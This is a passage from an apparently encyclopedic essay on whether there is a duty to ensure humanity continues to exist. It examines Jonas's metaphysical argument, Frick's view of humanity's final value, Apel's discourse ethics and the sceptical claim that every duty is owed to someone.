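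### Hösle's objection

Tiarsmith takes a different objection from the German philosopher Vittorio Hösle's *Ontology and Ethics in Hans Jonas* (2002), that being makes good and evil equally possible and so cannot help anyone tell them apart. Tiarsmith applies this to the capacity to choose purposes. A torturer uses that capacity as much as a rescuer does, so it may be valuable only as a means to good actions rather than good-in-itself.

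Jonas has an answer to the first part of this. At this point he is claiming only that the capacity to choose should continue to exist, not trying to tell good actions from bad ones. Similarly, people use language both to lie and to tell the truth, and someone can want it to survive without expecting it to show which statements are true.

Tiarsmith's further point does not follow either, because a capacity can have evil uses and still be good-in-itself. Many people value knowledge for its own sake, although poisoners need it too.

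Jonas still has to explain why he values a capacity that people use for cruelty. He explained that only a being who can respond to a moral demand can act immorally by ignoring it. A world without the possibility of evil would therefore have no morality, and he thought such a world would be worse. This makes his position coherent but gives no reason to accept it to someone who does not already value morality in this way. Jonas is entitled to assume the second step, and Hösle does not refute it, but neither Jonas nor his defenders have proved it.

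### From "ought to be" to "ought to do"

Jonas considered the third step true by definition. In his view, to call something good-in-itself is already to say that it ought to exist, so anyone who asks why it ought to exist has misunderstood the phrase.

He distinguished this "ought to be" from the "ought to do" of ordinary duties. Suppose a planet too far for anyone to reach is full of life. Jonas would say that this life ought to exist, but that nobody has a duty to protect it, because nobody can affect it. In a later essay, he explained that a duty arises when the good thing is vulnerable and within someone's power.

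Most people already accept something like this fourth step. If a child is drowning in a pond, the duty to help falls on a bystander who can swim. *Hans Jonas' Reversion of the Responsibility Concept* contrasts this with older theories, in which the powerful, such as God or a sovereign, required their subjects to justify themselves. For Jonas, the powerful have to justify themselves to the vulnerable, and their responsibility grows with their power.

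Tiarsmith objects that the idea of what "ought to be" adds nothing. On Jonas's view, humanity ought to exist whether an unforeseen asteroid or a reckless government destroys it, but only the government would do wrong. If astronomers saw the asteroid coming a hundred years ahead, people would have a duty to try to save humanity. In each case, people's duties depend on what they can know and do. Tiarsmith concludes that the question belongs to ethics and needs no metaphysics.

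Jonas is right that power helps to determine who has a duty. But people also have power over heaps of gravel, and they have no duty to preserve the gravel. The fourth step works only if something else determines which vulnerable things are worth protecting. Jonas's second and third steps are meant to do this, so a critic who drops those steps needs a replacement.

### Why humanity comes before other living things

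If the capacity for purpose is good-in-itself wherever it occurs, Jonas's argument may imply too many duties. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic kills millions of organisms that, on his account, were trying to survive, which raises the question of whether she fails in a duty to each of them.

Jonas accepted part of this consequence. He thought people should stop killing the great whales even if stopping hurt people's immediate interests, and he suggested that they hold the whole living world in trust. On Tiarsmith's reading, the duty applies only where human power is the threat, so people must save the whales but need not rescue every species that is losing out to its competitors. This reading does not help the doctor, however, because she kills the bacteria herself.

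Jonas also suggested, without working out the details, that beings with more sophisticated purposes should take priority. People can choose their own ends, whereas other animals get theirs from instinct. Evolutionary biology gives this ranking little support. Vogel (2017), in *Evolution and the meaning of being*, quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who pointed out that a parasite with almost no anatomy left may be as well adapted as a large, agile predator. Jonas can reply that he was ranking degrees of freedom, not success in surviving, but then he needs a separate reason to think that more freedom means more value.

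Jonas's most distinctive answer was that only human beings can bear responsibility. He wrote that every living thing is an end for itself, and that human beings differ only in being able to take responsibility for the others as well. Without people there would be no responsibility in the world, so he thought that people must first ensure that humanity continues to exist.

This explains why only human beings have duties, but not why their own survival should come first. Life lasted for more than three billion years without anyone to look after it, and whales need protection mainly from people. If humanity mattered only as a guardian of other species, those species might be better off without it. Jonas therefore needs to say that responsibility is valuable for its own sake, which is a new value judgment that he cannot derive from the fact that organisms have purposes.

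*Responsibility to Others in the Future* adds that Jonas may be guilty of dogmatic humanism, since he did not explain why other animals cannot rise above their own interests. This objection is less damaging, because Jonas claimed only that human beings are the one kind of being *known to us* that can bear responsibility. If elephants turned out to be able to answer for what they do, people would have the same reason to protect elephants, and no less reason to protect humanity.

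### The newborn

Jonas wanted at least one case in which anyone could see that a fact brings a duty with it, and he chose a newborn baby. "Look and you know," he wrote. He thought that the people around a newborn can tell, merely from its breathing, that they must take care of it.

Suppose a man finds a baby on his doorstep. The baby has made no agreement with him and may never do anything for him in return. It cannot claim a right or even understand that it is in danger. He may feel no affection for it, but he still has to bring it inside. Wolsing, in *Responsibility to Nature?*, describes care as an unequal relationship in which one side has knowledge and power and the other is weak and dependent. Jonas took parents' care for their children as the model for all responsibility, including political responsibility.

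This is a strong counterexample to the idea that people have duties only to those who can do something for them in return. It therefore removes one common reason to doubt that the living have duties concerning later generations.

Jonas's example of the newborn does much less to support his theory of nature. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no responsibility when they see a newborn, and that even one such person would show that Jonas's view is not universally valid. That standard is too strict, because a man who steps over the baby and feels nothing still has a duty to help it.

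A greater problem for Jonas is that other theories explain the example just as well. The baby can suffer and has an interest in staying alive, so on Feinberg's account it has rights. One can accept this without believing that purpose as such is good-in-itself. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, thinks one may grant Jonas's claim about the baby, but finds it far from clear that people therefore have a duty to care for every living being.

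### From a newborn to people who do not exist

The newborn also differs from future people in that it already exists. Someone who leaves it to die wrongs it, so the duty to care for it is a directed duty. The duty to ensure that humanity exists is non-directed, and people who make the pact to have no children do not abandon a newborn. The example shows that people can have duties without reciprocity, but not that they can have a duty owed to no one.

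Jonas saw this difference. Earlier in the book, he wrote that parents' duty to look after their child does not imply a duty to have children, and that such a duty would need a different basis.

Jonas's solution was to treat humanity itself as the vulnerable thing, since it already exists and people have the power to end it. Chernilo quotes him as saying that no commandment could have required the invention of human beings, but that once humanity exists, "even if initially by blind chance", it is committed to continuing.

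Keeping a language alive is similar. People who want Welsh to survive must hope that children not yet born will learn it, but they are trying to preserve a language that exists now. If the duty to ensure that humanity exists is like this, it is a duty to preserve something that already exists rather than to give merely possible people the benefit of life. This reading makes Jonas's step from the newborn to the future much easier to accept.

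However, Jonas's argument from purpose concerns individual organisms. Under the pact, each person keeps the capacity for purpose until she dies, and nobody destroys a being that has it. Humanity as a species does not eat, breathe or try to survive, so it does not have purposes in the sense its members do. Jonas therefore also needs the premise that there should always be new individuals with this capacity.

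It is also not obvious that if something ought to exist, it ought to exist forever. Human beings have existed for roughly 300,000 years. Someone might say that this is long enough for the good in question to have been real, just as a symphony is complete when it ends. Jonas's imperative rules out this conclusion, but his account of purpose doesn't explain why.

### The economic argument and the later essay

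Jonas had tried to derive the duty once before his 1979 argument, in a 1974 essay on economics responding to the economist Adolph Lowe. Lowe thought that modern technology could guarantee people's basic needs and so leave them free to pursue many other economic goals. He believed that economists could not say which of these goals were legitimate and would have to ask philosophers.

Jonas replied that economics already contains a standard, because economies exist partly for the sake of descendants. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, needs food but has no economy, so bodily need alone cannot explain economic life. Economic activity that makes future economic life impossible therefore defeats one of its own aims.

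This argument is attractive because Jonas needed only the purposes of a familiar human practice, not a theory of value in the whole of nature. But Tiarsmith's example of the shipwrecked sailors already counts against it, and Tiarsmith adds that biological needs lie behind every human action, good or evil. A thief has to eat as much as a baker does, so the need to eat cannot show which of them is acting well.

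Even if the argument worked, it would give reasons only to people who wanted economic life to continue. The last generation could agree that its economy would end but not care. In his 1979 argument, Jonas at least tries to explain why they ought to care.

Jonas made his third attempt in "Toward an Ontological Grounding of an Ethics for the Future", which began as a lecture after the 1979 book had appeared. This time he started with responsibility, which only human beings, as far as we know, can bear. He thought that we recognise intuitively that this capacity is valuable as well as distinctive, and wrote that its value "surpasses all that has gone before". He concluded that anyone who has the capacity must help to ensure that it continues to exist, which requires that there be people in the future.

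This version avoids two of the earlier difficulties. Bacteria cannot bear responsibility, so Jonas does not have to explain why people may kill them. He also no longer has to derive a duty concerning humanity's future from the purposes of individual organisms, because he says directly that those who bear responsibility now must make it possible for others to bear it later.

Jonas admitted that an argument from intuition was not a proof, and Tiarsmith rejects the argument for this reason. Tiarsmith says that if one person finds it obvious that there ought to be people in the future and another does not, the first cannot answer the second, and her intuition justifies no more than a preference would.

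This is too harsh, since every argument has to start from some assumption. The 1979 argument also starts from an axiom, which Vogel says Jonas accepted on the basis of "intuitive certainty". The later essay is no worse in this respect, and it makes the assumption easier to see.

A more serious problem is Jonas's step from having responsibility to having a duty to ensure that responsibility continues. A firefighter must put out fires, but her job does not give her a duty to ensure that there will always be firefighters. If there were no more fires, nobody would need firefighters. Jonas would reply that responsibility is valuable in itself, not only as a means of dealing with particular problems. That may be true, but then the whole argument depends on this one judgment, and the fact that we have responsibility adds no further support.

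### Does the duty need this foundation?

Vogel is sympathetic to Jonas but doubts that his philosophy of nature can do without theology. In his last writings, Jonas speculated that matter has always contained a "cosmogonic eros", a striving to organise itself into living things, and wrote of nature's intentions concerning human beings. Jonas insisted that his imperative did not depend on religious belief, but Vogel finds it hard to understand how such intentions could exist without someone who has them.

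This is a problem for Jonas's late speculations more than for the 1979 argument. An organism can have purposes even if the matter that formed it had none, so someone who rejects the "cosmogonic eros" can still accept all six steps.

Vogel also worries about Jonas's whole approach. If people have reason to protect life only because a metaphysical argument succeeds, they have no reason to protect it if the argument fails. Vogel is not sure that responsibility for future generations needs such a foundation, although he thinks nobody should dismiss Jonas's attempt merely because metaphysics is out of fashion.

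Tiarsmith is more critical, concluding that all three arguments fail and that Jonas was wrong to think he needed metaphysics. Jonas had asked what gives moral demands their authority. If the answer is a person's conscience, one can ask what gives conscience its authority, and so on. Jonas stopped at being itself, because he thought that anyone who questioned its authority would have to appeal to something beyond it. Tiarsmith replies that if something can have authority without getting it from elsewhere, ethics itself might be that thing. He then tries to defend the duty without Jonas's account of nature.

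Tiarsmith's reply shows that Jonas's foundation is not the only possible one, but not that ethics can provide its own authority. It also does not affect the more modest part of Jonas's argument. Someone who already believes that human freedom and responsibility are good-in-themselves has a strong reason to think that people must not destroy them, whatever she believes about bacteria or the origin of matter. But Jonas also wanted to convince people who do not share this belief, and the purposes of living things do not give them sufficient reason to adopt it.

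## Grounds for the duty that do without Jonas's metaphysics

Philosophers who share Jonas's conclusion but not his account of living things can argue for it in other ways. Some value humanity for its own sake. Others argue that anyone who takes morality seriously must want there to be beings who can practise it. A third argument could start from a duty to ensure that there is justice in the world. None of these arguments relies on the rights of people who may never exist, so any duty they establish is non-directed. But they may establish only a reason to ensure that humanity exists, not a duty to do so. A reason counts in favour of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it, whereas someone who breaks a duty without justification acts wrongly.

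### Happy lives and kept promises

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that we have reason to want humanity to survive because humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means to something else. He rejects the most obvious reason, that billions more people would live happy lives if humanity survived.

Frick thinks that well-being matters on condition that someone exists, just as keeping a promise matters on condition that someone has made it. If Anna promises to water her neighbour's plants, she has a reason to water them, but she has no reason to make promises merely so that she can keep them. Similarly, parents have a strong reason to make their child happy, but the happiness a child would have is not in itself a reason to have one.

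The philosopher Jan Narveson used the comparison with promises before Frick did, arguing in 1967 that utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness they produce, need not try to fill the world with happy people. Tiarsmith reports that Narveson then concluded that people may prefer a universe with human beings in it but have no moral reason to. Frick accepts something close to Narveson's premise, so he needs a reason for humanity's survival that does not come from the happiness of the extra people.

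### Broome's greediness objection

Frick's first step depends on the *intuition of neutrality*, the idea that adding a person whose life is worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. He considers an objection to it from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose three people exist and a fourth may be born. Each number below measures how well one person's life goes, and any positive number means a life worth living.

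- A = (3, 2, 5, no one)
- B = (3, 2, 5, 1)
- C = (3, 2, 4, 4)

C is better than B. The same four people exist in both, and in C the fourth person gains three units while the third loses only one.

"Neutral" cannot mean that A and B are exactly equally good. If they were, C would be better than A, because it is better than B. But by the same rule C would be exactly as good as (3, 2, 4, no one), which is worse than A, so C would be both better and worse than A.

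So neutrality has to mean something looser, that adding the fourth person makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. This avoids the contradiction, but it implies that A is not better than C. C is better than B, so if A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which neutrality rules out. This is odd, because going from A to C combines a bad change, the third person's loss, with a supposedly neutral one, the fourth person's arrival, and together they ought to be bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows the loss. He worried about its effect on decisions about climate change, which harms people and also changes who is born and how many.

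The comparison with promises suggests a reply, which is to look at the reasons someone would have when choosing between each pair:

- Between A and B, the fourth person's life gives no reason either way.
- Between B and C, she exists whatever happens, so the condition holds and her gain outweighs the third person's loss. There is more reason to choose C.
- Between A and C, she exists only in C, so the happiness she would have there is no reason to choose it. The third person's loss is a reason to choose A.

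On this view the loss still counts, but the reasons do not fit into a single ranking. People have reason to choose A over C and C over B, but no reason to choose A over B. Broome treats "better than" like "taller than", which could never produce such a pattern. A defender of conditional reasons can answer that outcomes have no fixed ranking apart from the choices people face. That position is coherent, but an economist who wants to rank climate policies from best to worst will find it hard to accept.

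Alternatively, a defender of neutrality can keep the ranking and admit that A is not better than C. Someone may be unable to say whether life as a cellist or life as a vet would be better for her. A commute ten minutes longer would make the vet's life slightly worse, but she probably still couldn't say which life would be better. When two options are very different, making one slightly worse often leaves them just as hard to compare. This makes greediness less mysterious, but it doesn't remove Broome's practical worry that a government could excuse a harmful policy by pointing to the extra people it brought into existence.

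### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Neutrality seems to imply that humanity's survival doesn't matter, at least apart from the interests of living people. Frick's second step gives a reason to care about it. As Fanciullo explains in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Frick compares humanity to wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures, which people value for their own sake. Frick holds that responding properly to humanity's value requires being disposed to ensure that it survives.

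Valuing something that can last normally includes wanting it to last and being prepared to help preserve it. If a man said he treasured an ancient forest but saw no reason to object when a company planned to fell it, his neighbours would doubt that he treasured it.

Someone can also value a kind of thing without wanting as many examples of it as possible. A person who values snow leopards wants the species to have a secure future, but need not want as many leopards as the mountains can feed. Similarly, the final value of humanity can give people a reason to keep humanity in existence without giving them a reason to maximise its numbers. Frick can therefore deny that additional happy lives count in favour of survival and still think that extinction would be a serious loss.

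Frick's approach also avoids a problem in Jonas's argument from purpose. That argument concerned individual organisms, so it could not by itself show that the pact to have no children was wrong. Frick attaches the value directly to humanity, which the pact would end. He also does not need humanity to have interests. Feinberg denied that a species has any, but a forest or a painting can have value without having interests.

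Frick still relies on a judgment of value that he cannot derive from anything more basic, but many people already make such judgments. Anyone who thinks that the loss of a leopard species or a small language would be bad in itself needs a reason to think differently about humanity, which created every language and is the only species known to admire other species. Someone who thinks that only happiness and suffering matter will reject the comparison, because she will deny that species and languages have final value.

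### How much is humanity's final value worth?

Fanciullo raises a difficulty for any view that gives humanity's existence a value beyond the well-being of the people in it. In a small version of his example, a future contains a thousand lives, each either barely worth living (+1) or barely not worth living (−1). This future is presumably better than extinction if all the lives are worth living, and presumably worse if none are. If the lives all start at +1 and change to −1 one at a time, at some point the future must stop being better than extinction.

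For someone who simply adds up well-being, this happens exactly when the total is zero. If 500 good lives and 500 bad ones cancel out, the future is exactly as good as extinction. Someone who also believes that humanity has final value has to choose between two answers.

She could say that the future stops being better than extinction as soon as the total falls below zero, as it does with 499 good lives and 501 bad ones. Fanciullo replies that humanity's final value then makes a difference only when good and bad lives balance exactly, so that value seems hardly worth mentioning.

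She could instead say that final value outweighs some surplus of bad lives and put the line later, perhaps at 400 good lives and 600 bad ones. But then she has to explain why it isn't at 399 and 601. Fanciullo thinks any answer would be arbitrary.

She might try to avoid drawing a line by saying that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction. Fanciullo illustrates the idea with Einstein and Bach. Neither was clearly the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more paper by Einstein would not have made him clearly the greater. But if a future in which every life is bad is definitely worse than extinction, the sequence must still change at some point from "neither better nor worse" to "worse", and the same question arises there.

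A supporter of final value can also say that there is a correct line but nobody knows where it is. Fanciullo accepts that this is possible and that he has not shown such views to be false. He thinks only that their obscurity counts against them, since adding up well-being always gives a clear answer.

His case against the first answer doesn't work against Frick. It assumes that good lives already count in favour of humanity's survival, so that humanity's final value adds almost no further reason. Frick rejects that assumption. On Frick's view, even if all thousand lives were good, their goodness would give no reason to bring that future about, and the whole reason would come from the value of humanity.

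The charge of arbitrariness is stronger, but it applies to almost everyone who values more than one kind of thing. Nobody can say how many headaches burning the last copy of *Hamlet* would have to prevent to be justified. Most people conclude that the comparison is hard, without concluding that *Hamlet* is valuable only for the pleasure it gives. Adding up well-being gives clear answers only if we know precisely when a life is worth living, which nobody does, and it brings back the repugnant conclusion.

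Frick's defence of the *asymmetry* creates a harder problem. On this view, the misery of a possible life is a reason not to create it, but its happiness is not a reason to create it. Any long human future will contain some miserable lives. If the happy lives cannot offset them, humanity's final value has to outweigh all that misery on its own. Frick thinks that the reason to preserve humanity "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives were not worth living, but Fanciullo rightly says that we learn little from this about how strong the reason is.

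### Must morality want to continue?

Tiarsmith answers Narveson differently. He points out that there will still be morality whether we choose a larger or a smaller happy population, because either way there will be people with duties to one another, but the choice between humanity and no humanity determines whether there will be any morality at all. He thinks Narveson cannot consistently say both that people must follow the utilitarian principle and that it is a matter of taste whether anyone is left to follow it.

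The argument has four steps:

1. Some moral principle is objectively binding, and not just an expression of preference.
2. Anyone who holds such a principle must hold that it is valid in the future as well as now.
3. No one can follow a moral principle unless there are beings who can freely choose their ends, as humans can.
4. So anyone who accepts a binding moral principle must also accept a duty to preserve such beings.

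In Tiarsmith's version of Jonas's imperative, people must act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of ethics". He doesn't say which moral principle is correct, so a Kantian and a utilitarian could both accept his conclusion. He admits that he has no reply to someone who denies that any principle is binding. He is arguing against people like Narveson, who believe in moral duties but not in this one.

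The weak point is the move from the second step to the fourth. The rule that doctors must keep their patients' secrets would still be a good rule in a world where nobody fell ill, although no one would have a chance to follow it. Likewise, Narveson can say that anyone alive in the year 3000 will be bound to promote happiness, which affirms that his principle will be valid. The second step requires no more than that. He does not have to add that someone must be alive then.

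Another of Tiarsmith's premises could close the gap: if ethical conduct has objective value, every instance of it ought to be preserved. This is very close to Jonas's claim that whatever is good-in-itself ought to exist, so Tiarsmith drops Jonas's account of nature but keeps one of his most disputed steps. The premise also has strange consequences. Forgiving someone is often admirable, but nobody should insult a friend to give her something to forgive. Much ethical conduct is valuable as a response to a situation that people have no reason to create, and Narveson and Frick make the same point about promises.

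### Apel and the community of everyone who argues

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) tried to prove that there is a binding moral norm, which Tiarsmith assumes. With Jürgen Habermas he developed *discourse ethics*, which bases norms on what people could agree to in free and equal discussion. In *Die Situation des Menschen als ethisches Problem* ("The human situation as an ethical problem", 1982), Apel argued that anyone who seriously argues has already accepted such a norm.

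A sceptic who gives reasons for saying that no moral norm is binding treats the question as one to be settled by arguments, not threats, and her listeners as people who can judge those arguments. She has to treat everyone else the same way, because a true claim must withstand objections from anyone. In Apel's terms, she presupposes an *ideal communication community*, in which all human beings are equal partners and settle their disagreements, including those about how to act, only by arguments that everyone could accept. If she argues against the norm of settling disagreements this way, she relies on it while denying it.

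Bruneault (2012), in *Comment définir une éthique pour notre civilisation technologique ?*, traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that reality is what inquirers would finally agree on if they could continue their inquiry indefinitely. No single scientist or generation can complete that inquiry. In a passage Bruneault quotes, Apel wrote that the unlimited community must achieve what no finite community can, since a finite community can die out or perish in a catastrophe.

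From here, little further argument seems needed to reach a duty to keep humanity in existence. In a 1973 essay, Apel gave people two aims: to ensure the survival of the human species as the *real* communication community, and to make that community more like the ideal one. The second aim requires the first and explains why the first matters. By 1982, he thought the danger of nuclear war and ecological destruction called for a "macroethics", in which humanity takes joint responsibility for the effects of its collective actions.

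Apel has one clear advantage over Jonas in that he accepts Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" and does not try to find norms in biology. He looks instead for what people must already have accepted in order to argue about anything. He answered Jonas at length in *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (1987).

Bruneault finds Apel's proof of the basic norm compelling but doubts that the norm is strong enough to show that there must be human beings in the future. For example, everyone affected by the pact to have no children can discuss it as equals and without threats, and everyone agrees to it. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* explains that Apel's principle requires people to take account of all human needs, as claims that someone could put forward and justify to others. An empty world contains no needs and no one to put them forward,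 so the pact seems to satisfy Apel's norm unusually well.

Apel could reply that the people who make the pact are claiming that it is right, and therefore that it would withstand every objection from an unlimited community. But by carrying it out, they ensure that nobody can ever raise a new objection. This is a good reason to distrust any generation that considers itself wise enough to decide the question permanently.

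It does not prove that the pact is wrong, however, because a claim can be true even if nobody remains to test it. The last mathematician alive could prove a theorem, and her proof would be no worse for having no later readers. Apel himself says that people who argue anticipate the ideal community "counterfactually", treating it as real although it is not. People can hold their decision to that standard by asking what others would say, without ensuring that others will exist to say it.

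Bruneault's solution is to combine the two philosophers, using Apel to prove that some norms are binding and Jonas to supply the substance that Apel's rules for discussion lack. But if Apel's theory needs Jonas's to show that humanity must continue, it is not an alternative to Jonas's metaphysics on that point.

### A duty that there be justice

Sanklecha charges that duties to future generations are only conditional. A defender of justice between generations might respond by adding a duty to ensure that there is justice in the world.

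A possible starting point is Rawls's view that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions where they exist and to help establish them where they do not. If people must help to bring about justice where it is missing, perhaps they must also prevent a future in which it is missing everywhere. This proposal has some appeal, because justice seems to be more than the absence of injustice. Nobody would call the Moon just, for example, although there is no injustice there. Someone who cares about justice may therefore want a world in which people treat one another fairly, which requires that people exist.

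Sanklecha objects that the preconditions of justice are also the preconditions of injustice. Justice requires people who live together, want some of the same things and cannot all have them. The same circumstances make theft and slavery possible. So if the value of justice is a reason to preserve these conditions, the badness of injustice seems an equally good reason to end them. An empty world would contain neither, so anyone who derives a duty to preserve humanity from the value of justice has to explain why losing justice matters more than avoiding injustice.

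She might answer that the means to a good end can often be abused. A surgeon has to use a scalpel even though people can also kill with one. Likewise, those who have a duty to bring about justice must keep humanity in existence, and must then work to ensure people treat one another justly.

This would be a good answer if everyone already agreed that there is such a duty. The surgeon must pick up the scalpel because she has a patient who needs the operation. The question about humanity is whether people must ensure that there is justice at all, or must only be just to whoever exists. Rawls's natural duty suggests the second, since he was thinking of existing people who live without just institutions. Nobody thinks we should settle the Moon so that there can be fair courts there. The proposed duty therefore assumes the unconditional requirement that it was supposed to explain.

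### Does the same objection defeat the argument from preconditions?

Tiarsmith notes that the preconditions of moral action also make immoral action possible. He concludes that at least some of them are morally neutral in themselves, but thinks morality must still require people to preserve them.

Whether Sanklecha's objection affects Tiarsmith depends on which of his premises he uses. If beings who can choose their ends are valuable because they make good conduct possible, their capacity for bad conduct has to count as well. Tiarsmith allows that the capacity to choose ends may have only instrumental value. A future of mostly cruel people might then be worse than one without people, and he would need to estimate how people will behave before he could claim a duty to preserve them.

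In his argument from consistency, he claims only that nobody can hold a moral principle binding and be indifferent to its future. The objection does not apply, because this argument does not weigh good conduct against bad. But the argument still fails, because a principle can be valid even if no one exists to follow it.

The objection does even less damage to Apel. Language makes lying possible as well as honest argument, but a liar succeeds only because her listeners expect people to tell the truth, while honest people do not depend on liars. Apel's basic norm also does not rest on a prediction that honesty will be more common than deceit. His difficulty is deriving a duty to keep the conversation going from that norm.

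Frick can answer the objection as Jonas answered Hösle's, because something valuable for its own sake can have bad uses and still be worth keeping. Tiarsmith and the defender of justice could both give the same answer if they said that the capacity for morality is valuable for its own sake. They would then rely on much the same judgment as Frick.

### Comparison with Jonas

| Ground | What has value | Duty or reason | How long humanity must last |
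|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's metaphysics | The capacity for purpose, and above all for responsibility | A categorical duty | Indefinitely |
| Final value | Humanity itself | A reason that sufficiently bad lives can outweigh or cancel | At least as long as it can flourish |
| Preconditions of morality | Ethical conduct, and the beings capable of it | A duty, if any moral principle is objectively binding | As long as possible |
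| Preconditions of argument | A community that settles disagreements by argument | A duty for anyone who argues | Indefinitely, since inquiry has no final date |
| Justice in the world | Just relations between people | A duty, if justice must exist and not only govern whoever exists | As long as people can be just |

Frick's conclusion is weaker than Jonas's, which is partly an advantage. Few people will agree with Jonas that humanity should continue even if it is mostly unhappy, and Frick does not ask them to. However, other things could also outweigh Frick's reason, perhaps including people's wish not to have children. Frick can say that the people who make the pact let something precious disappear, but he needs a further argument to say, as Jonas did, that they have no right to do it.

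How long humanity must last is a difficult question for all of these views. Frick's examples of natural wonders, artworks and cultures are mostly things people want to keep. But someone who thinks human history is more like a symphony could agree that humanity has final value and still not mind if it ended at a fitting point.

Tiarsmith follows the duty furthest into the future. He cites a forecast that the sun will be 40 percent brighter in 3.5 billion years and the oceans will boil away, and infers that people alive then would have to try to settle other planets, perhaps several, so that a single disaster could not kill everyone. For now, he thinks, the duty requires people to keep the Earth able to sustain life for as long as possible. He adds that if beings elsewhere in the universe could also act ethically, people would have a duty not to destroy the conditions for their ethical conduct,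 and that the existence of such beings would not excuse humanity from preserving the conditions for its own.

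## The view that every duty is owed to someone

Philosophers who defend the duty on these grounds cannot name anyone whom the last generation would wrong by ending humanity. To a sceptic, this suggests that the last generation would do nothing wrong. Applied to the pact in which everyone freely agrees to have no children, the sceptic's argument has two premises:

1. An act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it wrongs.
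2. The pact wrongs no one.

It follows that the pact is not wrong. Parfit called the first premise the *No Complainants Claim*. If that claim is true, all duties are directed, so nobody can have a non-directed duty to ensure that humanity exists, however valuable humanity may be.

The premise is attractive because it fits most familiar wrongs. People who explain why Ben should not keep Anna's 50 euros will mention Anna. R. Jay Wallace develops this pattern into a general theory in *The Moral Nexus* (2019), where every moral duty corresponds to someone's claim. The premise also gives people a reply to busybodies. When a neighbour disapproves of how a couple lives, the couple can often reasonably ask whom they are wronging.

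### Narveson and Heyd

Narveson, in *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, starts by separating rights from things that people merely praise or recommend. In his usage, if people may force someone to do something, then somebody has a right to it. A government that taxes its citizens for the sake of later generations therefore treats those generations as having rights. Helping them may be kind or admirable, but that alone doesn't justify forcing anyone to do it.

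He argues that future generations have no such rights. People owe things to their banker and grocer largely because they have made agreements with them, and nobody can make an agreement with people who do not exist. He imagines a person, A, who can decide whether to create B and would like to offer B existence on condition that B asks for less. But B cannot accept the offer before existing, and once B exists, A can no longer withhold existence.

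Narveson also retells a story about an Austrian playwright who was asked why he did nothing for future generations and replied by asking what they had ever done for him. The playwright was joking, but Narveson thinks that people who don't care about the future deserve a serious answer. He answers that the rest of us can manage without their help. Most people want humanity to continue. Parents look after their children, who will look after theirs, so humanity can have a long future without anyone thinking about remote descendants.

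He hopes that people will exist for a long time, perhaps always, but he considers this "a matter of sentiment". Someone who would prefer an empty world has "weird taste in worlds" and is free not to have children, but that person and parents have no business telling each other that they are acting wrongly. Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, had already treated humanity's survival as a shared interest, not a moral requirement, and concluded that it could not justify forcing anyone to have children for the good of the species.

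This position is consistent and more humane than it may sound, but it relies too heavily on affection for children to protect later generations. Loving parents can still use a pesticide that makes their great-great-grandchildren infertile. Narveson replies to such worries that later people will know far more than we do, and he concludes that people should do nothing now about a threat that develops slowly over centuries. But some slow damage becomes irreversible before anyone knows how to repair it, and if humanity dies out, there will be no later people with better knowledge.

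The Israeli philosopher David Heyd reached a similar conclusion from a claim about value. In *Genethics* (1992), he argued that things are good or bad only for people who exist, or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, an empty world would not be bad, because there would be nobody for whom it was bad. Heyd's claim goes further than Narveson's argument about rights. If it is true, nothing is good-in-itself in the way Jonas thought, and humanity cannot have the final value Frick claims for it.

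Heyd is right that only creatures with minds can value things, but it doesn't follow that a thing can have value only by being good *for* someone. Suppose a composer burns her only copy of a symphony that nobody has heard, and then dies content. Her friends may think it a pity that the symphony is gone, even if they don't like music and would never have gone to hear it. They are the ones judging, but they don't regret a loss to themselves. Heyd could say they are confused, but he would need to show this, since many people make such judgments.

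Both sceptics also have trouble explaining why it would be wrong to create a miserable life. Narveson says that parents who knowingly have a child who will face a hard life violate no duty to the child, because before the birth there is no child to owe anything to, and afterwards it is too late. The same reasoning would excuse a couple who knowingly conceived a child who would live for one year in constant pain. Heyd accepted a similar conclusion. Parfit's wording of the first premise is more plausible because it counts people who *will* exist. The suffering child will exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy child whom nobody conceives never will. A sceptic who adopts this wording can condemn the couple and still defend the pact.

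### Who could waive the duty, demand it or lose by its breach?

Whether the pact wrongs anyone depends on what makes a duty owed to one person and not another. Căbulea May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, calls this a "direction problem" and discusses the control, demand and interest theories, concluding that all of them face serious difficulties but none can be dismissed outright. When Ben borrows money from Anna, all three theories imply that he owes the duty to repay it to her, because she can cancel the debt, she can demand the money, and she loses if Ben keeps it.

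Control theorists hold that Ben owes the duty to Anna because she has power over it. Hedahl (2013), in *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, lists the powers that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had in mind: the holder of a claim can waive the duty, decide whether to enforce it after a breach, and waive any compensation. Hedahl objects that infants have none of these powers, although people can wrong them. An adult also seems unable to waive other people's duty not to enslave or torture her, yet they owe that duty to her.

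Control theorists hold that a duty is owed to whoever has the power to waive it. People who never exist cannot waive a duty. If the duty to ensure that humanity exists were owed only to the living, they could release one another from it by agreement. But Jonas held that no generation may decide that humanity has lasted long enough. If nobody has the power to waive the duty, a control theorist has to conclude that it is owed to no one.

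Demand theorists look instead at who has the standing to demand that a duty be fulfilled. In *Rights and Demands*, a reply to questions about her book of that name, Margaret Gilbert treats Ben's duty to Anna as equivalent to Anna's standing to demand repayment. One difficulty is that other people can make demands too. If a man is kicking a stranger, a passer-by may tell him to stop. Only the stranger can demand this as something due to *him*, but Hedahl points out that demand theorists still have to explain this difference. He also describes a parent who has promised each of her two children the same gift but can find only one such gift. She still has a duty to each child, but they cannot both properly demand the gift.

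Someone who will never exist can never demand anything, and appointing a representative doesn't solve the problem. A guardian can make demands for an infant, and a lawyer today might speak for the people who will drink from the poisoned groundwater in 300 years. But in the case of the pact, there is no one to represent, now or later.

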